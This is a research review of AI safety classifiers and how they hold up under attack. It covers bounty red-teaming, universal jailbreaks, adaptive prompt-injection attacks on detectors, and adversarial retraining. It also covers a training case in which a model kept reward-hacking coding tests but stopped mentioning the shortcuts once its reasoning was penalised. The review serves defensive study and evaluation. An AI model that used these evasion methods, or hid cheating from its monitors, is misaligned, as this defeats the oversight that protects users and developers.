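The same formulas, with different constants, fitted the other families and tasks, although one type of probe needed an extra constant. When Wu and Wei fitted the formulas to a family's smaller models, the formulas predicted the error on the next larger model to within 0.02 in 72% of cases. These results suggest that developers' most capable models will also be the easiest to monitor with probes.

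The laws describe average performance on examples similar to the training data. AUROC covers all thresholds, while an operator cares about the few that produce hardly any false alarms. Wu and Wei included known jailbreak templates but did not search for inputs that would fool a particular probe, so a low floor does not mean the probe is hard to evade.

### Open-weight safety classifiers

Anthropic keeps its classifiers private, but other developers release the weights of theirs, so anyone can download and run them. Meta's Llama Guard established the usual approach, in which a language model checks requests and answers against a list of risk categories. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, describes a classifier that follows Anthropic's approach of generating training data from written rules. The classifier screens only requests and comes in two versions, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion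 parameters.

HaloGuard's developers built about 1.26 million training and test examples from a constitution with 46 parts and 2,940 subcategories. Of these examples, 35% are harmful requests, 48% are harmless requests close to a forbidden topic, and the rest are ordinary requests. For each harmful subcategory, the developers created a harmless counterpart with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, such as history, law or journalism. A classifier that flags every mention of a firearm would therefore wrongly flag the harmless examples in the firearm pairs.

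Language can become a misleading cue in the same way. For an early version, the developers translated only the harmful requests into other languages. The classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm and confidently flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". The developers then translated both the harmful and the harmless request in each pair into every language they covered.

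Across seven public benchmarks, the smaller version of HaloGuard averaged an F1 score of 90.9 and the larger one 92.1, compared with 87.0 for the best of the other open classifiers tested. HaloGuard led outright on four benchmarks. For three of those, its developers had taken real phrasing from the benchmark's training portion, though never from the test portion. This probably raised its scores, so its advantage on unfamiliar data may be smaller.

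The smaller version missed 9.5% of harmful requests and flagged 4.3% of harmless ones. For the larger version, the developers give two different false positive rates, 3.5% and 4.7%. All three false positive rates are far above the 0.1% to which Anthropic calibrates, but the benchmarks contain many borderline requests while WildChat contains mostly ordinary ones, so these rates cannot be used to judge which classifier is better.

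### What generated training data can and cannot supply

Generated data can cover a written policy far more evenly than collected conversations do. A developer can count the examples in each category and fill the gaps, or change a rule and generate new examples to match. *BARRED* (2026) describes a method for training classifiers entirely on data generated from a policy and a few unlabelled examples. These small classifiers were more accurate than general-purpose models many times their size. The paper also warns that generated datasets often lack the full variety of a task and that labels from language models contain many errors.

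Generated text also reflects the patterns of the model that wrote it. *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (2026) cites earlier findings that such text amplifies biases and differs linguistically from human writing, and that models repeatedly trained on it lose rare events. For a safety classifier, these include unusual ways of asking for something harmful. HaloGuard's developers add that generated requests tend to look too clean, so a classifier may learn the generator's style instead of the policy.

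Developers try to reduce these habits in different ways. HaloGuard's developers modelled their generated requests on the length, tone and vocabulary of real ones. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which covers AI agents, used 74 open models to write the training data. Each model produced risky requests paired with similar harmless ones. Using many models should reduce the influence of any single model's style, but not of habits that all the models share.

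Checkervarty measured how much accuracy a probe loses when it is trained on generated data. Probes trained on examples from the same sources as the test conversations reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00. Probes trained on generated examples of the same kinds of conversation levelled off at 0.84 to 0.96, even with more examples. Showing a language model some of the source conversations and having it write new instructions for the generator raised the AUROC by up to 0.23. Some of the source conversations were not written by people, so the gap between generated examples and the target data is only partly a gap between machine and human writing.

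The number of examples a probe needed depended on what it had to detect. Probes for harmful replies performed close to their best after about 80 generated conversations, because training on one kind of harm also made them much better at detecting the others. Probes that checked whether a model had followed its instructions needed several hundred, since training on one kind of failure helped little in detecting another. Wu and Wei's probes often needed thousands, probably because the examples in each pair differed by only a few words, which left fewer easy cues.

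*Lessons learned from generation of toxic texts with LLMs* (2025) tested models that rewrite insulting text politely. The models trained on generated insults all did worse than one trained on human-written insults. The human data contained 390 different insults. The generated data contained fewer, and one of the models used to generate it repeated a single swear word more than 15,000 times. The tested models rewrite text rather than classify it, but a classifier trained on such a narrow vocabulary would probably miss unusual insults too.

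The other study, *Towards Safer AI Moderation* (2025), found that existing safety classifiers gave consistent results on generated hate speech but did poorly on real Twitter posts. It attributes this to the classifiers overfitting to generated text. That is plausible, but the real posts were also more indirect, so a classifier trained on human writing might have struggled with them too.

Conversely, toxicity classifiers trained on human writing often meet generated text that differs from anything in their training data (*Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, 2025). *NodeSyn* (2026) tested safety classifiers on queries about self-harm. One classifier passed 13.69% of the human-written queries as safe, but 56.35% of the queries that a language model had generated to be more complex. Some of these queries may have been safe to answer, so the figures are not true miss rates. But they suggest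 that a classifier can look reliable on human-written tests and still pass many requests that a language model has written.

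## How safety classifiers have fared under attack

Developers test safety classifiers on stored conversations and through red teaming, in which people attack a system with its owner's permission and report which attacks worked. Anthropic has published detailed red-teaming results for its Constitutional Classifiers.

### The first bounty programme and a public test

To test the 2025 prototype, Sharma and colleagues gave participants ten forbidden questions and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single strategy that got detailed answers to all ten. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype refused too much ordinary traffic for practical use, which probably explains some of its resistance to attack.

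In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public test with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it and had more than 300,000 exchanges with the system. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. A second case was borderline, because the participant had to supply parts of the last answer.

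The test was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker could learn only by trying to follow the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal operation it could have investigated suspicious users and updated the system. On the other hand, participants had only a week and competed for a top prize of $20,000, while someone who seriously wanted a weapon might spend much longer.

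### Four systems compared

Cunningham and colleagues tested later systems with much the same design. Participants received eight questions about the weapons that the classifiers cover and looked for one strategy that would work on all of them. The maximum reward was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the campaign.

To grade the answers, the researchers had a model without safeguards answer each question. Language models then turned its answers into a list of key points for each question. An answer from the guarded model counted as harmful if it covered at least half as many of these points as the unguarded model's answer. A strategy that reached this level on at least six of the eight questions counted as a high-risk vulnerability.

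| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million queries | Strategies that worked on all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.9 | 1 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0 |
| Final system, with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0 |

Participants reported spending an average of 27 hours finding each of the four universal jailbreaks for the oldest system, and 100 hours finding the one for the exchange classifier. Attacks on the final system totaled an estimated 1,736 hours and uncovered one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours to find.

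Together, the three newer systems had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the rate of the oldest. These counts are too small to rank the newer systems against each other. If the final system were as weak as the cascade, we would expect an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in its 198,000 queries, so finding one is little evidence of an improvement.

Cunningham and colleagues also changed the conditions for the last two systems. They replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and showed participants the earlier questions with their grading criteria. Most of this should have helped the attackers, so the newer systems may be somewhat stronger than their rates suggest. The rate also depends on how participants work, because someone who sends thousands of nearly identical queries lowers it without testing anything new.

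Bounty participants may not be the strongest attackers. In a footnote, Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. The zero in the table therefore reflects who took part as well as how strong the cascade was. Anthropic announced that no red-teamer had yet found a universal jailbreak for the final system. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) reports a fully automated black-box attack that produced universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers and defeated the input classifier of OpenAI's GPT-5.

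Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the software around a classifier could let harmful exchanges through even when the classifier itself worked, so they recommend testing the complete system.

### Adaptive attacks on prompt-injection detectors

Companies also use classifiers against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in emails, web pages or files that an AI agent reads on a user's behalf. The attacker hopes the agent will follow them, for instance by sending private data to a stranger. The classifier screens the text and blocks it if it seems to contain planted instructions.

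Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences, including four of these detectors. Three of the detectors, Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard, were small language models trained on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth was Google's Model Armor, whose design is not public. The attack used an adaptive automated search, which repeatedly revised the planted text using the detector's verdict and confidence score on each attempt. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, and 71% of the time against PIGuard.

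Nasr and colleagues held an online competition in which more than 500 participants produced hundreds of successful injections against the detectors. The researchers compared the participants with automated search on a selection of scenarios. The participants collectively succeeded in all of them, while the automated search succeeded in 69%.

Many of the successful texts resembled the routine notes and procedures that an office agent reads, so a detector could catch them only by also flagging a lot of ordinary text. More training examples might not solve this, because whether an instruction is legitimate can depend on who wrote it, and the text alone may not show that.

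Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on the attacker's computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. They also let the search use confidence scores, which MalGAN's attacker did not have. The 71% and 90% figures therefore do not show how often an attacker with fewer resources and only yes-or-no answers would succeed.

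### Published jailbreaks against six filters

Two months later, *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reached a much more favourable conclusion about filters. The study ran ten published attack methods on seven language models and checked whether six filters would have caught them. It used 417 harmful requests, each paired with a harmless request on the same topic. Nearly every attack method could be detected by at least one filter.

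The table shows their results for filters that screen the user's prompt. The second column gives each filter's lowest and highest detection rates across eight attack methods against GPT-4 Turbo. The other columns cover requests without a jailbreak.

| Filter | Jailbreak prompts flagged | Plain harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 1–100% | 77% | 5% |
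| Llama Guard | 39–100% | 96% | 6% |
| PromptGuard | 97–100% | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 24–100% | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 0–97% | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 93–100% | 99% | 14% |

PromptGuard flagged every harmless request, so its high detection rate here is not evidence that it can tell attacks from ordinary text. Including it also weakens the headline finding that at least one filter detects an attack, because a filter that flags everything will always meet that condition. The results for o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI that the researchers asked to judge the text, are stronger evidence. It flagged at least 93% of the prompts for every method in the table, at about one cent per conversation.

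Even o3 flagged 14% of the harmless requests. The researchers chose these to resemble the harmful ones, for example by asking about the history of bombs, so the rate on ordinary traffic would be lower. But a filter for a public service would still need a higher threshold for flagging requests, which would let more jailbreaks through.

Screening answers as well as prompts closed some of the gaps. One attack method disguised requests much better than replies, so OpenAI's moderation service flagged only 1% of the prompts but 53% of GPT-4 Turbo's answers to them.

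### Fixed and adaptive tests

The two studies are compatible because they tested different kinds of attack. Xin and colleagues used fixed attacks. As they acknowledge, earlier researchers had designed most of these to overcome a model's own refusals, on systems without a filter. Nasr and colleagues designed each attack against the specific defence they were testing and revised it until it worked or they gave up.

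A simple calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a filter catches 97% of attempts, so each attempt has a 3% chance of passing. If an attacker makes n independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.03)^n.

If a filter detects 97% of attacks in a fixed test, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Real attempts are not independent. The chance is lower if they all share a weakness that the filter recognises, and it can be higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

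Nasr and colleagues tested the same defences against existing attacks and an adaptive search. Two of the defences changed how the agent's instructions presented text rather than classifying it. Existing attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95%. MalGAN's old and new samples had produced the same kind of contrast in malware detection.

Anthropic's results contain a milder version of this gap. On a fixed set of 10,000 generated jailbreak prompts, the 2025 classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, which shows that they stop most attacks of known kinds. In the public test, people who could adjust their attacks needed six days to get past a system of the same type.

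Fixed tests are still useful because many would-be attackers copy a jailbreak they found online and give up if it fails. Nasr and colleagues agree that detectors can stop such unsophisticated attacks. A fixed test also allows two versions of a classifier to be compared on the same material, but it cannot establish how much effort a capable attacker would need.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a 2026 report on the model's safety testing, includes a test of the company's monitoring system on a fixed set of difficult conversations. These came from real traffic, internal investigations and generated examples. The system caught 94.8% of the high-risk conversations in biology and 80.6% in cybersecurity.

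In the same results, the system caught 87.7% of biology cases from the prompt and 89.7% from the model's output. If the two checks missed cases independently, together they would miss 0.123 × 0.103, or about 1.3%. Assuming the overall figures count anything that either check flagged, they missed 5.2%. In cybersecurity, they would be expected to miss about 5% but missed 19.4%. Conversations that get past one check are evidently more likely than others to get past the second, so multiplying the miss rates of several layers makes a system look safer than it is.

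The guarded model can also refuse requests itself. OpenAI reports that, on its own set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. These figures exclude the effect of the separate classifiers, and they also come from a fixed set of jailbreaks.

### How long experts need

OpenAI thinks any model probably has some universal jailbreaks, and says it aims to make them hard to find. Given that aim, the most informative measurement is how long a skilled attacker needs to find one.

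By December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested models from several companies and found universal jailbreaks for every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Some systems took much more effort to break than others. For two leading models released six months apart, AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to get past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse and more than 7 hours to get past the second's.

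Part of that increase arose because the experts used a publicly known weakness against the first model but had to develop a new jailbreak for the second. Still, a defence that forces specialists to develop a new attack is a real obstacle for everyone else, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer than 7 hours.

The protection is also narrow. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies described a model that took about 5 hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful topics. Companies have concentrated their strongest classifiers on a few kinds of request. Biological misuse may also be easier to guard against, because fewer legitimate users need the forbidden material.

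Harmful cybersecurity requests are hard to tell from legitimate ones because defenders and attackers ask for much of the same help. In spring 2026, AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours, according to the technology news site The Decoder. It worked on every malicious cybersecurity request that OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

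AISI's times are shorter than the 27 to 100 hours that Anthropic's bounty participants reported for universal jailbreaks. However, the figures come from different systems, the bounty hours are self-reported, and AISI's testers do this work professionally. Both sets of figures show that a single skilled person or small team can succeed in days or less, and no published test has shown a system resisting experts indefinitely.

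More capable models have not proved much harder to attack. AISI found that scores on a science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attacks across the models in a public competition. Resistance appears to depend mainly on how much work the developer puts into safeguards. A more capable model can be easier to exploit if it can interpret a disguised request that its weaker classifier cannot.

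### Whether the answer is still useful

Altered malware must still run. Similarly, a jailbreak works only if the guarded model can interpret the altered request and give a correct, detailed answer. The more an attacker disguises a request to get it past the classifier, the greater the risk that the model misinterprets it or reasons badly.

Cunningham and colleagues measured this loss for two evasive strategies by applying each to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one strategy and to 49% with the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would give 25%. The first strategy removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second about half.

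Such a loss in answer quality may give more protection than the percentages suggest. A malware author can run an altered file on a spare computer to see whether it works, but someone who asks for dangerous instructions because they lack the expertise usually cannot tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one. The gap between the two strategies still worried Cunningham and colleagues, who expected attackers to find others that degrade the model's answers less.

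In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five sets of science questions, mostly about biology. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking for the answer and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model in the comparison, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy when jailbroken, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum reasoning effort lost 7.7%.

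The main reason seems to be that stronger models can decipher disguised text that weaker ones misread. Malware attackers get no similar help, because a corrupted program still fails on a better computer. As the guarded models improve, attackers on AI systems can therefore disguise their requests more heavily and still be understood.

An average over 28 jailbreaks includes many that the classifiers would block anyway. Zhu and colleagues therefore ran the jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology requests and checked which exchanges got past Anthropic's deployed classifier. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past it. Some of those that often succeeded lowered the model's accuracy by about a third, but the one that evaded the classifier most reliably lowered it by less than 5%. A jailbreak can therefore often evade the classifier and still leave the model able to give useful answers, at least on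 multiple-choice questions.

The loss was greater on questions that required reasoning than on those that mainly required recall. It was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on a set of biology questions that needed the least reasoning. The loss may be greater still on longer tasks. In a preliminary test on a task with many steps, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on average. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless advise developers not to rely on this loss in a safety case, the written argument that a model is safe enough to release.

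## Retraining safety classifiers on generated attacks

Skilled attackers can get past safety classifiers within days and often still receive useful answers, so a company has to keep updating its classifiers after release. MalGAN evaded every retrained detector in Hu and Tan's ten rounds of retraining, which suggests that the updating might never end. Whether the same happens with safety classifiers depends partly on what generates the attacks. The generator can be a language model that imitates attacks the company has already seen, an attacking model that trains alongside the classifier, or the guarded model itself.

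### Variants of an observed jailbreak

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Rapid Response* that a company should watch for successful jailbreaks and retrain quickly on the few it finds, because fixed defences had a poor record and attackers had publicly broken some within hours of release. In their method, a language model reads an observed jailbreak, summarises its strategy and writes imitations that ask for other harmful things. The researchers call this proliferation, and they attempted 1,000 imitations for each strategy.

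They tested the method on six published jailbreak strategies, such as encoding the request in a cipher or leading a conversation gradually towards a forbidden topic. For each strategy they also prepared an altered version that the classifier never saw in training, such as a different cipher. Llama Guard 2 screened the prompts for three models: GPT-4o and two smaller open ones.

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the imitations. Retraining the classifier on them, together with harmless prompts from WildChat, worked best. With a single observed example of each strategy, it reduced the share of attempts that got a harmful answer by 99.6% for familiar strategies and 93.6% for the altered versions. Another method used a language model to write text-matching rules, which resemble antivirus signatures. These also worked well on familiar attacks, but their effectiveness fell much more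 on the altered ones.

When the researchers retrained the classifier on the full set of imitations, about 1.3% of all test attacks still succeeded. When they used the same amount of data but made it up of the one real example repeated, about 12% did. The choice of language model had a less consistent effect. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest lowered the success rate by about 40%, but some stronger models did worse than weaker ones.

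These results look much better than those from MalGAN's ten rounds, but Hu and Tan retrained their generator against each new detector. Peng and colleagues chose their altered versions in advance, so nobody searched for a way past the retrained classifier. Hu and Tan's forest also detected every new sample from the generator it had trained on, and the 99.6% is the same kind of result. The 93.6% shows only that the protection extends to moderate changes. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know the method might design attacks to exploit it, and leave this to further research.

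Peng and colleagues set the retrained classifier's threshold to keep the original refusal rate, and its refusals of harmless WildChat prompts rose only slightly. They note that training on other WildChat prompts probably helped, so the classifier might refuse more harmless prompts in different traffic.

Proliferation also removes a disadvantage Hu and Tan saw for antivirus companies, the long time they need to collect enough samples. With proliferation, a company can start from one example, but it still has to notice that example. Peng and colleagues assume the company can identify harmful answers after users have received them, for instance through a review too slow to run during the conversation. They therefore expect the method to work best when misuse takes many successful exchanges, and think it may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious harm.

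### Keeping up with new attacks

Piet, Chow and Alrashed (2025) found in *JailbreaksOverTime* that detectors trained only once eventually failed as jailbreaks changed. However, universal jailbreaks changed slowly enough for self-training to remain effective. In self-training, a classifier labels new traffic and then trains on its own labels, so people do not have to label every new example.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) measured how much training a classifier needs to adapt to a new kind of jailbreak. The classifier took between 2 and 38 update steps to reach its best detection rate, with a median of 2. It needed only 2 steps for jailbreaks based on a fixed template. Detection of more complex ones improved more slowly and often levelled off at a lower rate. These counts exclude the time a company needs to find an attack and confirm that it works.

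*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a retraining system in a live service. A classifier with 1.7 billion parameters labels each conversation, while a second system searches the same traffic for failures caused by new forms of jailbreak or by harmful topics that the classifier doesn't yet cover. Each confirmed failure starts a round of retraining, and the researchers followed the classifier through six rounds.

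Failures on new jailbreaks and failures on new topics probably need different responses. Training the classifier on imitations of a new jailbreak teaches it to recognise forbidden content in another form. Before the classifier can be retrained on a new topic, somebody has to decide what it should forbid.

### Training an attacker and a classifier together

Rapid response begins only after an attack has succeeded. Joint training is meant to find attacks earlier by training an attacking model and a classifier against each other. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens* to build DuoGuard, a small classifier for English, French, German and Spanish. They mainly wanted to make up for the shortage of safety data in languages other than English.

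DuoGuard's generator is a language model with eight billion parameters and no restrictions on harmful content. It takes an example that already has a label, harmful or harmless, and writes a new version in one of the four languages. The new version keeps the original's label. The generator's reward for it is

r = −log p_θ(y | x̃),

where x̃ is the new version, y is the label, and p_θ is the probability that the classifier gives to that label. If the classifier gives a harmful text a 95% probability of being harmful, the reward is about 0.05. If it gives the text 5%, the reward is about 3.0. The generator also earns a high reward for a harmless text that the classifier flags, so it searches for false alarms as well as missed attacks.

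The generator writes eight versions of each example. Training then makes it more likely to write the versions that the classifier got wrong and less likely to write those it got right. The researchers add the misclassified versions to the classifier's training data and retrain it from scratch on everything collected so far. AutoRobust also kept earlier attacks in its training data.

Deng and colleagues prove that this game converges to an equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing alone. The game is

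min_θ max_φ E[−log p_θ(y | x̃)] − β · D_KL(p_φ ‖ p_ref),

where p_φ describes the generator's output and p_ref the output of the model it started from. The term D_KL measures how far apart the two are, and β sets the penalty for that distance.

The proof gives limited protection for two reasons. Like the original GAN proof, it treats the probability distributions as if training could adjust them directly. The penalty also keeps the generator close to its starting model, so even at the equilibrium, training prepares the classifier only for attacks that such a generator is likely to write, and an outside attacker can write others.

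On six English benchmarks, DuoGuard's average F1 score was 74.9, compared with 63.4 for a version of Llama Guard 3 with sixteen times as many parameters. DuoGuard did worse on two of the benchmarks, and one benchmark of toxic prompts accounts for 7.2 points of the 11.5-point difference. DuoGuard was also trained on about two million existing examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the generator.

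A comparison with the same classifier trained only on the existing examples is more informative. The first round of generated data substantially improved scores in all three languages other than English, especially Spanish and German. But English made up 81% of the existing data and only 13% of the generated data. Much of the gain may therefore come from better coverage of the other languages, which ordinary translation could also have provided, and less from the contest between the two models.

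Deng and colleagues tested DuoGuard on six fixed benchmarks and did not test it against an adaptive attacker, so their results show improved accuracy but do not establish whether it resists deliberate evasion.

### Stronger attackers in 2026

*DARWIN* (2026) makes the attacks more varied by maintaining a growing pool of jailbreak strategies and a table of probabilities for choosing the next strategy after a failed attempt. The classifier trains on each new batch of attacks, and the attacker then searches for strategies that still work. The aim is a classifier that recognises harmful intent behind many disguises.

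Joint training can also fail when one side is too strong. If the defender blocks every attack from the start, the attacker gets little information about how to improve, as happens to a GAN's generator when the discriminator rejects all its output. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) therefore trains the attacker on its own first. It then rewards several aspects of both models' outputs, partly to balance the defender's safety against its usefulness, since a defender rewarded only for avoiding harm could do well by refusing everything.

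*Peer Pressure* (2026) trains a population of attackers against a population of classifiers. This may make a classifier less likely to overfit to one generator's attacks, a problem that probably contributed to the failure of Hu and Tan's forest. The attackers rewrite harmful prompts, and the classifiers screen them for a larger guarded model whose weights the attackers can't see. An attack succeeds only if the classifier passes the prompt and the guarded model then gives a harmful answer. A prompt too garbled to elicit a harmful answer therefore counts as a failure, as should altered malware that no longer runs.

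### Four rounds of attack and defence

*FORK* (2026) reports the experiment closest to MalGAN's ten rounds. It alternated four updates of an attacker with four updates of a guardrail. The attacker could make five attempts at each task and use what it learned from earlier refusals. *FORK* then tested every version of the attacker against every version of the guardrail. The table shows how much each newly trained attacker gained against the guardrail it had trained to beat.

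| Guardrail | Success rate of the previous attacker | Success rate of the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| After its first update | 35.9% | 37.5% |
| After its second update | 31.2% | 35.9% |
| After its third update | 37.5% | 39.1% |

After its second update, the guardrail lowered the average attack success rate by 64.2 percentage points compared with no guardrail, without reducing the completion of ordinary tasks. Further updates brought no overall improvement, and the average attack success rate stayed between 32.7% and 37.5%.

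In MalGAN, each round moved the detection rate from 100% back to 0%, but in *FORK* neither side gained much after the early rounds. The attacker's gains are uncertain because the test had only 65 cases, so a difference of 1.6 points is about one case. Still, the guardrail stopped improving while roughly a third of the attacks succeeded, which would be far too many for a filter against weapons misuse.

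The tests reused the training cases, so they measure how training progressed, not how the guardrail would do on new cases. The attackers also came from the training process. AutoRobust's results come from a test against a freshly trained attacker, but the DuoGuard and *FORK* figures do not. Those figures show no sign that MalGAN's complete reversals recur with safety classifiers, but they don't rule out that a new attacker could cause them.

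### When the guarded model is the generator

A developer can also use a classifier's score while training the guarded model. The model produces an answer, the classifier scores it, and training reduces the reward when the score is high:

R = R_task − λ · f(x).

Here R_task is the reward for doing the task, f(x) is the classifier's score for the model's output x, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Like MalGAN's generator, the guarded model is now trained to lower a classifier's score. The developer wants the score to fall because the model behaves better, but the score also falls if the model behaves just as badly in a way that the classifier doesn't recognise.

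Suppose a model earns 1 point when its code passes a test. An honest solution passes 60% of the time, so it earns 0.6 on average. A shortcut that exploits a flaw in the test always passes, but a classifier that reads the model's written reasoning deducts 0.8 if the reasoning mentions the shortcut. The shortcut therefore earns 0.2 if the reasoning mentions it and 1 if it doesn't. Once the model produces a shortcut without mentioning it, training reinforces that behaviour. If the classifier also recognised unmentioned shortcuts, the honest solution would earn the most.

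In October 2026, Google documented a real case in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning during training. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. Over the run, the frequency of words associated with shortcuts fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

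The 61% refers to vocabulary, so it doesn't mean that the model openly took 61% fewer shortcuts. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from 89 to 80. Someone who monitored the vocabulary would have seen a large improvement while the model was taking more shortcuts.

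A comparison run supports the explanation that the penalty caused the change. In that run, the penalty no longer depended on the reasoning, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Researchers at OpenAI had reported a similar effect in 2025, when a penalty on a model's reasoning led it to stop writing about its cheating but not to stop cheating.

This evidence concerns written reasoning, which a model can change without changing its final solution. A harmful answer is harder to disguise because the user must be able to understand it. Training a guarded model against a classifier that reads its answers may therefore produce less concealment, though the incentive to conceal is the same.

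One precaution is to monitor the finished model with a separate classifier that was not used in training. It would have to differ substantially from the classifier used in training, because adversarial examples often transfer between models, and outputs that one classifier misses may also get past a similar one.

### Who confirms that an example is harmful

All these methods need correct labels. An analyst who doubts whether an altered file is still malware can run it in an isolated environment. There is no equally direct test for a rewritten request, because its label depends on a written policy and on what the guarded model does with it.

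DuoGuard gives each new example the label of the original, but a language model can lose the harmful part of a request when rewriting it. If the classifier then correctly labels the new version harmless, the training process counts that as a mistake. The generator receives a high reward, and the example enters the training data with the wrong label.

Retraining only on the classifier's apparent mistakes can turn a small share of wrong labels into a large one. Suppose the generator rewrites 1,000 harmful examples and 50 of them lose their harmful content. A classifier that is right 90% of the time misses 95 of the 950 harmful examples and correctly passes 45 of the 50 harmless ones. All 140 are still labeled harmful, so they count as mistakes and enter the training data. The share of wrong labels rises from 5% of the rewritten examples to about 32% of the selected ones.

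Deng and colleagues filter the generated data and use a step they call self-judgment, which should remove some of these labeling errors. The share that remains matters because, in one of Košťál and Jureček's malware collections, retraining did more harm than good once 20% of the added files had wrong labels.

A labelling model can also share the classifier's blind spots. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, a model based on Llama 3 labelled answers as harmful or not, and its labels were treated as correct. A closely related Llama model wrote the imitations, and Llama Guard 2 is also based on Llama 3. Models from one family may well make the same errors, and a test that relies on the same labelling model would not reveal them.

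Suppose that 100 of 1,000 jailbreak attempts get a harmful answer, but the judge detects only 60 of them. The company retrains the classifier on those 60, and the new version stops 57 of them and none of the other 40. The success rate measured by the judge falls from 6% to 0.3%, while the true rate falls only from 10% to 4.3%. Further rounds of retraining would not help with the remaining 40, because the judge never labels them as successful attacks.

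*Peer Pressure* addresses part of this problem by using separate judges for training and for reporting results. Both come from HarmBench, a public collection of tests for harmful behaviour. HarmBench's rules forbid training against the judge used for the final test. The two judges are built on different language models, so an attack that exploits the training judge's mistakes may not work on the other. They may still share some mistakes because the same project designed both.

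Self-training is especially exposed to shared blind spots because the classifier labels its own training data. If it confidently labels a new jailbreak harmless, training on that label makes it more likely to pass similar ones. The same happens to a malware detector that learns from mislabelled files. Piet and colleagues still found self-training effective, presumably because most new jailbreaks resembled older ones closely enough for the classifier to recognise them.

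Human judgement does not settle every case either. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that the classifier's developers reviewed the harmful requests it had apparently missed and attributed most of them to labelling errors in the benchmarks. Benchmarks do contain such errors, but the developers stood to benefit from that conclusion, so an outside review would be more convincing.

Piet and colleagues also tested a monitor that checks whether a suspected jailbreak can make a model answer requests already known to be harmful, rather than judging how the prompt reads. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, more than the trained detectors did, but it found some new attacks that the continually retrained detector had missed. The method is better suited to universal jailbreaks, which work with many requests, than to a disguise written for a single question, because that disguise may not work with the known requests.

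## What deployment gives the attacker

A retrained classifier is harder to evade if attackers cannot practise on it unnoticed. An antivirus product runs on its customers' computers, so an attacker can buy a copy and test malware against it in private. An AI company runs its safety classifier on its own servers, so an attacker has to send the company every attempt. Each attempt therefore takes more effort, and the company has a chance to notice the ones that succeed.

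### Testing antivirus products in private

In *Breaking the Black Box*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attacker can learn from private copies of antivirus products. They ran 11 products, ten of them commercial, on their own equipment with the default settings. The products returned only a label, malicious or harmless, and did not limit the number of queries.

For each product, the researchers submitted altered versions of malicious files and trained a neural network on the verdicts. Like MalGAN's substitute detector, this network imitates the product. It also predicts which parts of a file a verdict depends on. On average, the networks agreed with the products on 97.4% of test files.

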